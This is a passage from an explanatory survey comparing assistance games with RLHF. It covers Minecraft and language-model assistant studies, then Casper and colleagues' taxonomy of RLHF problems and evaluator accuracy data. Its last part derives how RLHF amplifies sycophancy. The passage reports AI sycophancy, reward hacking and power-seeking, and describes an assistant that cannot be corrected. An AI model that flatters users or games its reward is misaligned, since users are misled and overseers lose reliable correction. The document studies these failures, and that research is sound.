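| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% | 100% |
| Imitation, all sessions | 1.89 | 41% | 71% |
| piKL, all sessions | 1.98 | 75% | 91% |
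| Real people | – | 80% | 95% |

The reward-maximizing models built too fast and predicted people badly. The imitation models predicted people well but built too slowly. The piKL models came close on both speed and prediction.

Laidlaw and colleagues then trained an assistant with each of the eight models and tested every assistant with all eight. Assistants trained with the piKL models did best overall, and those trained with the two reward maximizers did worst. This is a drawback of the formalism, since the most convenient way to model people, as reward maximizers, produced the worst assistants.

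The chosen model, piKL, also plans as if the other player will do nothing, so the simulated person never picks an action in order to teach. In the office-supplies game, a large part of the benefit came from the human's willingness to teach.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give a small example of how much this can matter. A robot and a person have two blocks left to place. Shape A needs both at the side, and shape B needs one at the side and one on top. The person wants A, but the robot starts out 75 percent confident in B. She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as if she were alone, in which case a person who wanted B would be equally likely to start with either block. Its belief in A becomes

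$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.75 \times 0.5} = 0.4,$$

so it still favors B and puts its block on top. If she had started on top, it would have been certain of B and put its own block at the side. She gets shape B whatever she does, and the same happens whenever the robot's initial belief in A is below one third.

A robot that expects a person to signal her goal would instead reason that if she wanted B, she would have put her block on top, because that leaves no doubt, so a block at the side must mean A. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning is optimal and takes little computation in a class of games where each goal has an action that distinguishes it from the others, and the person loses nothing by taking that action. The proof also assumes that the person is almost perfectly rational, and their only test is this block-building example. Still, the example is a useful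 warning that an assistant can be uncertain about the goal, watch a person act, update by Bayes' rule, and remain impossible to correct.

### Results with simulated and real people

For the main comparison, Laidlaw and colleagues trained AssistanceZero with the piKL model based on all the sessions. They compared it with two assistants modeled on today's language models. The pretrained assistant learned to predict a builder's next action from 10,000 simulated sessions with the blueprints removed, much as a code-completion tool learns from existing programs. The fine-tuned assistant was the same network, trained further to imitate the experienced player who had assisted people in the recorded sessions.

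Working with the simulated person, AssistanceZero built about 26 percent of the structure, and the fine-tuned assistant built about 3 percent. The simulated person made 245 placements and removals when building alone, 241 with the fine-tuned assistant and 179 with AssistanceZero.

In a study, sixteen people then each built one house five times. The first time was for practice. The other four, in random order, were alone, with the fine-tuned assistant, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human assistant. Participants didn't know which assistant they had. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the fine-tuned assistant 1.7 on average, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer placements and removals with AssistanceZero than alone. They particularly liked how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. In one case, it built the walls too high,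 then removed the rest of the extra blocks after the person broke one.

These are impressive results for a method that many researchers had considered intractable. But they do not show that assistance games beat RLHF, because the study has no RLHF baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that RLHF is usually a single-agent method in which people judge one reply at a time, and that the Minecraft equivalent would be judging single actions. More than half of these actions are movements, and it is hard to say whether stepping left was better than stepping up. They add that fine-tuning alone often brings language models close to RLHF's performance.

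This difficulty applies mostly to judging one action at a time. Evaluators could instead watch recordings of two whole building sessions and pick the one with the better assistant, as Shani and colleagues' evaluators did with whole conversations. This would be expensive, though a simulated evaluator could make many of these comparisons.

Another difference is that the baselines only imitated, while AssistanceZero practiced for roughly 8 million steps, with the true blueprint determining the reward at each one. Some of its advantage may therefore come from practicing with a perfect reward, which is an improvement in feedback, and the experiment cannot separate that from the benefit of the assistance game.

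### Language-model assistants

A blueprint stays the same for the whole game, but requests to a chatbot often change during the conversation. In *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog*, Ma, Qu and colleagues (2025) give the example of someone who asks for cake ingredients, then specifies a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds that it must be dairy-free. They propose Open-Universe Assistance Games, in which a changing set of goals replaces the single fixed $\theta$. Each goal is a sentence in ordinary language, and the reward is the number of current goals the assistant has satisfied.

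Nobody can solve such a game exactly, so Ma and colleagues approximate the solution with a method called GOOD. After each exchange, a language model proposes sets of goals that the user might have and drops the unlikely ones. In one version, it also compares the sets in pairs and keeps a running score. The assistant acts on a set if its estimated win rate is at least 85 percent and the estimate is precise enough. Under their scoring rule, two wins out of two give an estimate of 83 percent, which is below the threshold, and three out of three give 87.5 percent, which is above it.

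The experiments with GOOD covered grocery shopping, a simulated household robot and two kinds of coding task. Language models played the users and judged the results. In every domain, at least one configuration of GOOD matched or beat assistants that relied on the conversation history or a summary of it, at slightly higher cost. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since there were several configurations to choose from and few human judgments.

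In a more informative side experiment, Ma and colleagues took 30 multiple-choice questions and had the method treat the possible answers as goals. When the right answer was among the 20 candidates, pairwise comparison found it every time, while asking a model directly for the most likely goal worked about 60 percent of the time. When a model had to generate the candidates itself, accuracy dropped to 33 percent, slightly below the 37 percent for a model that just answered the question. Careful inference over goals is of little use if the candidates don't include the right one. In Minecraft, by contrast, the network's format could represent every possible blueprint from the start.

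GOOD gives instructions to existing models without retraining them. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, come closer to what Laidlaw and colleagues have proposed for language models. They used reinforcement learning to train small assistants in conversations with a simulated user, whose intent was hidden from the assistant but visible to the language models that scored the conversation. Only the simulated user changed between runs.

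One simulated user was a language model instructed to play a person. The assistant trained with it earned higher scores in training, but in a study with 283 people, it won only 51 percent of comparisons with the untrained assistant. The other simulated user was the same language model fine-tuned on what real people had written to chatbots, and the assistant trained with it won 58 percent. Using a larger model for the role-playing user brought no clear gain. Suh and colleagues attribute the failure to unrealistic users, since role-playing models tend to be too cooperative and to write overly tidy messages. As in Minecraft, whether the training helped depended on the quality of the human model.

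An assistant can also help without working out what the user wants. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) describe their method as a special case of an assistance game that uses the person's ability to influence what happens next as a proxy for her unknown reward. Their coding assistant learns to write the predictable part of a program and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. To find that point in existing code, the method takes the longest continuation to which a language model assigns a high enough probability. In a study with 18 programmers, participants preferred this assistant to a baseline 78 percent of the time, and they deleted 26 percent fewer of the characters they had accepted. The training needed no human ratings. It also didn't reward the assistant for asking questions, so its success suggests that an assistant can sometimes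 handle uncertainty well just by leaving a choice to the user.

Prompting may achieve some of the same benefits. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) gave language models planning problems in which the user had left out some goals, and asked them to list all of the user's goals. None of the models asked a question without being told to. When they were told to ask, and another model answered on the user's behalf, the models identified the goals much better in some domains.

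### Algorithms with guarantees

None of these methods has been proven to find a good solution. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues, who presented their algorithms at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, give proofs but report no experiments. Their guarantee of about 63 percent of the best achievable reward applies to a game of many rounds in which each player acts once per round.

Even a small game with ten possible preferences and five actions for each player has $5^{10} \times 5^{5}$ joint strategies, about 30 billion. The algorithms avoid checking them all by exploiting diminishing returns. An assistant's strategy is a list that pairs each human action with a response, and each new pair adds less value the more good pairs the list already contains.

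The human and the assistant also have to coordinate while both are learning. In Ananthakrishnan and colleagues' solution, the human changes her strategy rarely and the assistant adapts quickly to each change. The average shortfall from the guaranteed level shrinks roughly in proportion to $T^{-1/4}$ over $T$ rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 10,000 times as many rounds. If the two agree on a code beforehand, it takes about 100 times as many.

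The proofs assume that the human follows the prescribed algorithm, that her preferences do not react to what the assistant does (though they may change from round to round), and that the assistant observes the true reward after every round. The last assumption matters most for the dispute over RLHF, because a deployed chatbot never observes the true reward.

### Sycophancy and reward hacking

No experiment with an assistance game appears to have measured sycophancy or reward hacking. The studies measured block counts, completed tasks, accepted suggestions, judges' scores and people's preferences. The Minecraft assistant couldn't flatter anyone because it couldn't speak, and it had little opportunity to exploit a faulty score because its reward came directly from the blueprint.

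The language-model experiments are more relevant, but they don't settle the matter. Suh and colleagues note that an assistant can overfit to the biases of the model that judges it, so they used different judges for training and for testing on a benchmark. That guards against one kind of reward hacking but doesn't measure how much of it occurred. Their study with real users asked people which assistant they preferred, and they might well have preferred a flattering one.

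## The case that human feedback is the limit

Suh and colleagues asked people which assistant they preferred, and RLHF trains on the same kind of answer. If a developer removed every weakness of RLHF except the limits of human feedback, the reward model would predict evaluators' verdicts perfectly, even for strange replies that nobody has judged, and the policy would always find the reply with the highest score. The assistant would then give people exactly what they would approve of, and most of its remaining faults would come from the gap between what people approve of and what is good.

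The best argument for blaming the feedback is that evaluators badly overrate some replies, and training makes those replies common once the policy finds them. This argument gets stronger as AI improves, because a weak policy rarely finds such replies and a stronger one finds them more often.

Real reward models and policies are far from perfect, though, so human evaluators might cause only a small part of RLHF's current failures. Determining how much they contribute requires a list of those failures and measurements of how often people misjudge.

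### Twenty-three problems

Casper and colleagues sorted 23 problems with RLHF by the part of the method where they arise. They labeled each problem either tractable within RLHF or fundamental, meaning that only a different method could fully solve it.

| Part of RLHF | Tractable | Fundamental | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Reward model | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Policy | 4 | 2 | 6 |
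| Joint training of reward model and policy | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| All | 13 | 10 | 23 |

The six tractable problems with feedback are mostly management problems. Evaluators may be unrepresentative (in one early OpenAI project, about half were aged 25 to 34). They may hold harmful opinions, or sabotage the data by rewarding bad behavior whenever a certain phrase appears. They make careless mistakes, they sometimes see only part of what happened, and developers may give them a skewed sample of conversations to judge. In an appendix, Casper and colleagues suggest remedies such as better selection, training and working conditions, quality checks, and showing evaluators everything the policy can see. They admit that carelessness is a borderline case, because nobody can eliminate it.

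Two of the fundamental problems with feedback come from the limits of people's abilities. People can't properly judge superhuman work on complex tasks. They can also be misled, however well they are trained, especially when optimization pushes a policy toward whatever fools them. The other two problems concern the effort of collecting feedback. Long conversations and careful judgments take more effort to collect than short or quick ones, as do scores, corrections or written comments compared with a choice between two replies. Budgets are finite, so developers always have to compromise.

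The reward model's first fundamental problem is that a reward function describes one person's values poorly and a whole society's even less well. A reward model can also generalize wrongly from correct labels, because no finite sample covers every possible reply, and optimizing an imperfect reward model always carries a risk of reward hacking. The policy may behave badly in new situations even if every reward in training was correct, and it may seek power, because power helps an agent achieve its goals. Casper and colleagues consider the problems of joint training tractable, since developers can reduce them by collecting fresh labels as the policy changes.

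### Whether most of the problems come from feedback

Feedback accounts for 10 of the 23 problems, more than any other group, and for 4 of the 10 fundamental ones, as many as the reward model does. Both shares are less than half, so the headings alone don't support the claim that most failures come from feedback.

The case is somewhat stronger if we group the problems by cause rather than by heading. Two of the problems listed under the reward model originate in people. One person's preferences depend on context and change over time, so a fixed reward function fits them badly, and different people want different things. Moving both problems to the feedback group brings it to 12 of the 23 problems and 6 of the 10 fundamental ones. Reward hacking could arguably move too, because Casper and colleagues attribute it partly to reward models learning what people approve of, which may not benefit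 them. That would bring the group to 13 problems, 7 of them fundamental.

But someone who blames the formalism can reclassify problems too. How a developer samples conversations has little to do with people's judgment. The choice between comparisons and scores is arguably part of the formalism, since it determines what can be learned from a given evaluator. Removing these two leaves 11 of 23, just under half, and 6 of 10.

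A count that changes this easily is weak evidence. Relying on it also means assuming that every problem is equally common and equally harmful, although Casper and colleagues don't estimate how common or harmful each one is. People's inability to judge hard tasks might do more damage than the other 22 problems combined, or it might matter only for future systems. The taxonomy is more useful as a list of mechanisms to investigate.

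### Which problems would persist under any method

A fundamental problem in this sense could disappear under another method. Casper and colleagues write only that a solution for hard tasks would mean no longer using human feedback "in the way that RLHF does," which leaves room for using it in another way.

Casper and colleagues explicitly call one of the ten problems, that a single reward function cannot represent a diverse society, a limitation of AI alignment itself. More sophisticated ways of combining people's judgments may help, but none can align one system with groups whose views conflict. Democracies face the same problem, and Casper and colleagues suggest judging RLHF partly by whether its way of combining preferences is acceptable.

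The reasons Casper and colleagues give for three other problems would apply well beyond RLHF. Any system that learns from a finite sample may go wrong outside it, including a reward model that generalizes wrongly from correct labels and a policy that misbehaves in new situations. The third reason is that power is useful to agents however developers train them. In their discussion, they describe the policy problems as instances of broader ones in machine learning.

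Three of the four problems that most clearly extend beyond RLHF have nothing to do with human judgment, which counts against the view that human feedback is to blame. The fourth concerns what people want, and it would persist even if everyone judged perfectly.

### How the better option loses the vote

Casper and colleagues give an example of what comparisons leave out. Evaluators always recognize that option A is worth 1. Option B is worth 10, but evaluators recognize this only 40 percent of the time and otherwise think it is worth 0. A might be a spreadsheet with tidier formatting, and B one with a corrected formula that most reviewers miss.

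A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, as guessing did against the clarifying question earlier. If the policy starts by choosing A and B equally often and the KL penalty is $\lambda = 0.2$, it chooses A about 88 percent of the time after training, and the average value of its choices falls from 5.5 to about 2.

Most verdicts here are mistaken, whereas the evaluators in the earlier example all judged correctly. Although it seems natural to blame the evaluators this time, asking them for scores would again produce the right ranking, because B would average $0.4 \times 10 = 4$ and A would average 1.

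Let $p$ be the share of evaluations in which the evaluator recognizes B's value. B wins most comparisons if $p > 0.5$, and it gets the higher average score if $10p > 1$, or $p > 0.1$. When $p$ is between 0.1 and 0.5, the developer can fix the ranking either by finding better evaluators or by asking for scores. When $p$ is below 0.1, scores don't help, and the developer needs either evaluators who notice what is good about B or a model of evaluators that accounts for how often they overlook it.

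People find it hard to put a number on quality, and they use the scale differently. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), three people independently graded the same ten responses to questions about business cases. Only 14 of the 30 pairs of grades for the same response (46.7 percent) were within ten percentage points of each other. The sample is tiny, but it illustrates why richer feedback also has drawbacks.

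### How often evaluators agree

A 60–40 split can arise without anyone making a mistake. Everyone might find the two replies almost equally good, or 60 percent of people might strongly prefer short answers while 40 percent strongly prefer long ones. A reward model fitted to the pooled verdicts learns the same gap between the two scores in both cases. Casper and colleagues cite a proof that binary preferences alone cannot identify a mixture of reward functions. They object that current methods treat disagreement as noise, which lets the majority win. *The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025), a position paper, makes a similar complaint and adds that attempts to make RLHF more inclusive tend to need many more labels and much more training.

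In three projects from 2020 to 2022 that Casper and colleagues cite, evaluators agreed with each other, or with the researchers, between 63 and 77 percent of the time. Two people flipping coins would agree half the time. Suppose every pair of replies has a right answer and each evaluator independently picks it with probability $q$. Two evaluators then agree with probability

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2.$$

Agreement of 63 percent corresponds to $q$ of about 75 percent, and agreement of 77 percent to about 87 percent. These estimates are rough because some pairs have no right answer and evaluators' errors are not independent.

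Experts who judge the work of more recent models agree at rates within the same range. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had experts compare finished professional work by people and by models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Each comparison took over an hour on average, and the experts agreed 71 percent of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) gives almost the same figure, 71.4 percent, for 5,651 comparisons of long research reports. Three experts judged each pair and were unanimous on only 57.8 percent of them. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life, so differences in taste probably explain some of the disagreement.

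Time and expertise may still make a difference. The average *GDPval* task takes an expert about seven hours, so the work is much harder to assess than a short chatbot reply. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also found that agreement fell when the systems being compared were close in quality and rose substantially when one was strong, one middling and one weak. The Bradley-Terry model predicts this, and disagreement over two nearly equal reports does little harm because it hardly matters which one wins.

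People can also agree almost perfectly when the criteria are objective. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters gave the same pass or fail verdict 99.8 percent of the time, using rubrics that asked for objective checks, such as whether a computed value was within a stated tolerance. Someone still has to decide what belongs in the rubric, and a good report is more than a list of correct values. But the result suggests that much of the disagreement comes from asking people for an overall judgment.

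### How often evaluators are right

Two evaluators who both favor longer answers will agree with each other and may both be wrong. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that people evaluating model answers relied heavily on length, formality and citation count, though they also reported being overwhelmed by the task, which may have affected the results. Measuring evaluators' accuracy requires cases where researchers already know the right verdict.

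In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked 475 crowd workers to check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The workers could search the web. Individual ratings were correct 75.1 percent of the time. Each sentence had 5.5 ratings on average, and using the most common rating for each sentence raised accuracy to 80.6 percent.

That is a small improvement. If five people are each right 75 percent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. The comparison is rough, because the workers chose among several categories, but it suggests that their errors clustered on the same sentences, where averaging can't remove them.

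An AI rater that searched the web was right 87.7 percent of the time. Jain and colleagues got their best result, 91.3 percent, by accepting the AI's verdict when it was confident and otherwise having people judge the sentence using the evidence the AI had found. When people also saw the AI's verdict and confidence, they relied on it too much. The reference verdicts also came from people, but from higher-quality raters. The workers' 75.1 percent accuracy therefore measures how far ordinary raters fall short of careful ones, a problem that Casper and colleagues would mostly consider tractable.

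One experiment suggests that people judge hard tasks badly even with plenty of time. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), people wrote summaries that each contained a deliberate, hard-to-detect flaw. Other people then listed every fault they could find, with no time limit. They found the planted flaw 27 percent of the time, or 45 percent when a model suggested criticisms.

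Casper and colleagues cited this experiment as evidence about a model's summaries. But people wrote the misleading summaries, so the 27 percent figure doesn't measure how often evaluators miss the errors that models make naturally. Evaluators do miss some of those errors. When a model wrote the summaries, people found something to criticize in 54 percent of them without help and in 78 percent with help. Saunders and colleagues had told everyone to read only as much of the source text as they needed, so people may have missed some flaws through lack of effort.

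The same doubt applies to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) reports that contractors like those OpenAI used for ChatGPT caught far fewer inserted bugs than models did, even though they spent a median of 50 minutes on each task. The paper attributes the gap mainly to short reviews, then to missing knowledge of the field, and last to the difficulty of the task. Better pay and hiring could fix the first two.

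Peer review is stronger evidence that the limit is hard to overcome. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarizes controlled trials in which reviewers of scientific manuscripts found between a quarter and a third of the inserted errors or weaknesses. Training the reviewers helped little.

Asking the model to explain itself may not help either. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 students judge whether a model's answers to competition math problems were correct. The students were right 83.6 percent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 percent when they also saw the model's reasoning. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so the reasoning probably didn't harm their accuracy, but it didn't visibly help. In a larger experiment with language models as raters, wrong answers from stronger models tended to be harder to catch.

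None of these studies tests the case that matters most for the argument, where no person can check the model's work. Measuring accuracy requires a trustworthy verdict to compare against, and in that case nobody can supply one by judgment alone. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check a formal proof. *A Human Audit of OpenAIs AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (2026) bases its confidence in OpenAI's results on formal checking combined with human reconstruction, but notes that people have not independently reconstructed every informal proof.

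### Where later taxonomies put the weight

*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) comes close to the feedback view, naming the scalability and quality of feedback as a main research bottleneck, along with the complexity of reward modeling.

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which they might fail. In one of these conditions, judging a piece of work is not much easier than producing it. That condition threatens RLHF, and also three techniques meant to reduce the burden on human evaluators or do without them:

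- feedback from AI judges;
- debate, in which two AI systems argue before a human judge;
- weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor.

It is not a problem for the other three techniques. One edits a model's internal representations, another builds a system that explains and predicts without pursuing goals, and the last has a person divide hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems to solve.

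So on this analysis the difficulty of evaluation reaches well beyond RLHF, as the feedback view expects. But Dung and Mai found a different weakness in six of the seven techniques, namely that a system may generalize from its training in dangerous ways. Casper and colleagues also considered that problem fundamental, and better evaluators would not remove it. (The comparison is exploratory, and assistance games are not among the seven.)

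Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) disagree more directly in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. They argue that the core problem, wherever the reward comes from, is that any practical reward compresses a complicated goal into a simple score. Good and bad outputs can then get the same score, and strong optimization finds the bad ones when they are easier to produce. The policy and the evaluator also adapt to each other, which can leave shared blind spots in place. On this account, a unit test has the same kind of weakness as a human judge, because it checks only some of the requirements.

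*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) replies that compression alone doesn't prove that reward hacking must happen, since a single number can rank outputs perfectly for a particular task. Travel time, for example, ranks routes perfectly for someone who only wants the fastest one. The paper also divides scoring errors into requirements the evaluator left out and requirements the evaluator assessed wrongly. This distinction is a useful correction to both sides, because careful evaluators reduce wrong assessments but can't make up for a requirement that nobody asked them to judge.

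*The Specification Trap* (2025) blames fixed representations of values, which become outdated as optimization changes the circumstances, for example by finding outputs the reward model never saw in training. This resembles the complaint that RLHF treats a learned reward as settled, but the paper counts assistance games, a proposed cure for that problem, among the four approaches that fall into the trap. The other three are RLHF, inverse reinforcement learning, and training on AI feedback guided by written principles.

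## Where sycophancy enters the training process

Sycophancy is a useful test of the two views because its path through RLHF is fairly easy to follow. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) traces it mathematically from evaluators' verdicts to the reward model and then to the policy. Roughly, a bias in the verdicts determines which way training moves the policy, and the strength of reward maximization determines how far.

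### From verdicts to behavior

In one of their test prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that she thinks it can. For each reply $y$ to such a prompt $x$, let $A = 1$ if the reply endorses the user's false belief and $A = 0$ if it corrects her.

A reward model can learn to favor agreement only from comparisons between an agreeing reply $y_1$ and a correcting reply $y_0$, which Shapira and colleagues call mixed pairs. If evaluators pick the agreeing reply with probability $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$, the mixed-pair bias statistic is

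$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\, y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

This is the average log-odds that evaluators prefer agreement to correction, taken over the replies that the starting model tends to write. It is positive when evaluators lean toward agreement.

The next quantity is the mean reward gap, the average score of agreeing replies minus the average score of correcting ones:

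$$\Delta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1}[\hat r(x, y_1)] - \mathbb{E}_{y_0}[\hat r(x, y_0)].$$

If evaluators' choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, then $\Delta(x) = B(x)$, meaning the reward model exactly reproduces the evaluators' preference for agreement.

The last step is the covariance theorem. Shapira and colleagues measure optimization pressure by $\beta$, which is $1/\lambda$ in the notation used earlier for the KL penalty. (It has nothing to do with the $\beta$ that measures an evaluator's reliability.) If $\pi_\beta$ is the trained policy and $\pi_0$ the starting model, then

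$$\Pr_{\pi_\beta}(A = 1) - \Pr_{\pi_0}(A = 1) = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big(A,\; e^{\beta \hat r(x,y)}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\big[e^{\beta \hat r(x,y)}\big]}.$$

Training makes agreement more common exactly when agreement is positively correlated with exponentiated reward among the starting model's replies. The same formula applies to any other feature of a reply, such as length. When optimization is weak, the change in how often the model agrees is approximately $\beta\, p(1-p)\,\Delta(x)$, where $p$ is how often the starting model agrees and $\Delta(x)$ is the mean reward gap. The direction of the change therefore depends only on the sign of $\Delta(x)$.

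### A worked example

Suppose evaluators prefer agreement to correction 62 percent of the time, whichever two replies they see. The reward gap is then $\ln(0.62/0.38)$, or about 0.5. Suppose also that the starting model endorses the false belief in 30 percent of its replies, and that $\beta = 2$. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by $e^{2 \times 0.5} \approx 2.72$, so the trained policy agrees with probability

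$$\frac{0.3 \times 2.72}{0.3 \times 2.72 + 0.7} \approx 0.54.$$

If 62 percent of the verdicts favor correction instead, the gap is $-0.5$ and the same training lowers agreement from 30 percent to 14 percent. The formalism is the same in both cases, which is good evidence for the view that the feedback is at fault.

People who blame the formalism can point out that at a larger $\beta$ of 10, the policy endorses the false belief about 98 percent of the time. This is the same kind of exaggeration that nearly eliminated clarifying questions in the earlier example. But if the 62 percent favors correction instead, the same $\beta$ nearly eliminates the false endorsements.

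Shapira and colleagues note that the effect almost vanishes if the starting model is confident enough to rarely agree with the false belief. However, this protection weakens as $\beta$ increases. A model that starts out agreeing 2 percent of the time agrees about 5 percent of the time after training at $\beta = 2$, but about 75 percent at $\beta = 10$.

### When the majority is a poor guide

Real replies differ in quality, and this complicates the example. Imagine that nine out of ten agreeing replies are smooth and beat a correction 62 percent of the time, while the tenth is so crude that it wins only 1 percent of the time. Agreement still wins 56 percent of all mixed pairs. But the average log-odds is now

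$$0.9 \times 0.49 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.02,$$

so very weak optimization would slightly reduce sycophancy. At $\beta = 2$, on the other hand, agreement rises from 30 to about 51 percent, because training nearly eliminates the crude flattery and makes the smooth kind more common.

Shapira and colleagues prove that responses agreeing with the user can win most comparisons yet have a lower average reward, and that the direction in which training changes agreement can reverse as optimization gets stronger. A developer who checks only how often evaluators prefer agreement could therefore miss the problem.

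The proofs also idealize RLHF by assuming unlimited comparisons, a reward model that can represent any scoring of replies, and a policy that reaches the exact optimum. When evaluators don't follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a positive bias guarantees a positive reward gap only if the bias is large relative to the error in the fit. For example, if all the relevant probabilities lie between 10 and 90 percent, a bias of 0.5 is enough only when the fitted probabilities are off by less than 4.5 percentage points on average.

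### Testing the prediction

Shapira and colleagues tested how often real reward models favor agreement, using factual questions from a test set introduced in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). In some prompts the user suggests a wrong answer, and in others the user challenges a previous answer by asking "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 agreeing replies and 64 correcting ones, then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models.

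The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, and this share was similar across three reward models of different designs, ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. So these reward models favored correction on most prompts, and sycophancy doesn't require a general preference for agreement. It can grow on the prompts where agreeing replies score higher while shrinking on the rest.

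They then tested whether the gap predicts behavior, using best-of-$N$ sampling, which draws $N$ replies and keeps the one with the highest reward. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on prompts with a positive gap and decreased on prompts with a negative gap. The prediction held even though these replies came from a different model than the replies used to measure the gap.

One weakness is that the researchers told the model to support the user's view when producing one group of replies and to put accuracy first when producing the other. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have responded partly to a warmer or more assertive tone. They also point out that commercial developers often use much larger reward models and private data.

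### What evaluators' choices reward

Shapira and colleagues' reward models learned from human comparisons, but their experiments don't show what the evaluators were responding to. Sharma and colleagues had studied this earlier, using 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's published data on helpfulness. They had GPT-4 describe how the replies in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and assertiveness. A statistical model then used these descriptions to predict which reply the human evaluator had chosen. It was right 71.3 percent of the time, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

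Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors of which reply evaluators preferred. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, and evaluators also rewarded truthfulness. But a 56 percent preference is enough to matter under strong optimization. It corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.24, which at $\beta = 10$ would raise agreement from 30 percent to about 83 percent if nothing else distinguished the replies.

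Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and compared convincing sycophantic replies, which endorsed the misconception, with replies that corrected it. The reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95 percent of the time. This comparison favored the sycophantic reply, because the correction gave no explanation and the researchers had picked the sycophantic reply as the most persuasive of 4,096 samples. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, the reward model usually scored it higher, but for the hardest misconceptions it still scored the sycophantic reply higher 45 percent of the time.

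Crowd workers showed a similar pattern, preferring the explained corrections overall but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were not the users who held the false beliefs, so the responses weren't flattering them, and they had no internet access. Their mistakes look like the missing-information problem and suggest that hiring people with no stake in the conversation isn't enough to eliminate sycophancy.

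The most direct evidence that the reward matters comes from an experiment that changed only the scoring rule. Sharma and colleagues prompted a model to be sycophantic, drew 4,096 replies to each misconception, and used a scoring rule to pick the best one. On the hardest misconceptions, the Claude 2 reward model picked a sycophantic reply about 75 percent of the time. An ideal scorer, which always ranks truthful replies above sycophantic ones, would have picked a sycophantic reply about 25 percent of the time, presumably because some sets contained no truthful reply. The amount of optimization was the same in both cases, so the scores account for the difference of about 50 percentage points.

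The same experiments also give some support to the view that RLHF wastes the information it has. Sharma and colleagues began each conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The same reward model then selected less sycophantic replies. It could apparently distinguish truth from agreement better than its ordinary scores suggested.

### Sycophancy before RLHF

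Maximizing a biased reward does not seem to fully explain sycophancy. If it did, sycophancy should appear during RLHF and grow with optimization. Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was already present when Claude 2's reinforcement learning began. During that training, the model became more likely to praise arguments the user liked and to repeat users' mistakes about who wrote a poem. But when the researchers applied best-of-N sampling to an earlier model, using the same reward model, both repeating users' mistakes and changing answers to fit users' guesses became less common.

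The covariance theorem allows for this because the covariance depends on the replies the starting model tends to write. One reward model can therefore push two starting models in opposite directions. But the theorem doesn't explain why the starting models were sycophantic.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of open models, from pretrained models to finished assistants, to find where sycophancy begins. They distinguished deferring to a claim in the prompt, such as "I think the answer is B," from giving up a correct answer after the user objects. Every pretrained model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and in most cases a professor's claim swayed it more than an unreliable stranger's. The pretrained models mostly kept their correct answers when the user objected, but every later version gave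 them up more often than the pretrained model it was built from.

This second behavior was already present after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies before training on comparisons. Later stages had no consistent effect. The behavior increased at every stage in one family of models, but in another it was highest after supervised fine-tuning and was then reduced by direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model.

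So an assistant can learn to back down without maximizing a learned reward. It could have learned this from the example replies, some of which may come from models that had already gone through preference training, but Yao and colleagues could not determine what was responsible. Their main tests used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters answering multiple-choice questions, so large assistants that reason before answering may behave differently. Whatever the cause, the finding is a problem for both views, because an assistance game that started from the same fine-tuned model would start with the same habit, and so would RLHF with perfect evaluators.

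Yao and colleagues also show why some measurements of sycophancy mislead. A user's suggestion changes a model's answer only if it shifts the model by more than the original answer's lead over the suggested one. Later training makes these leads much larger, so a finished assistant may change its answer less often than the pretrained model it came from, even though suggestions shift it just as much. Such an assistant looks less sycophantic, but it is also harder to correct when it's wrong.

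### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

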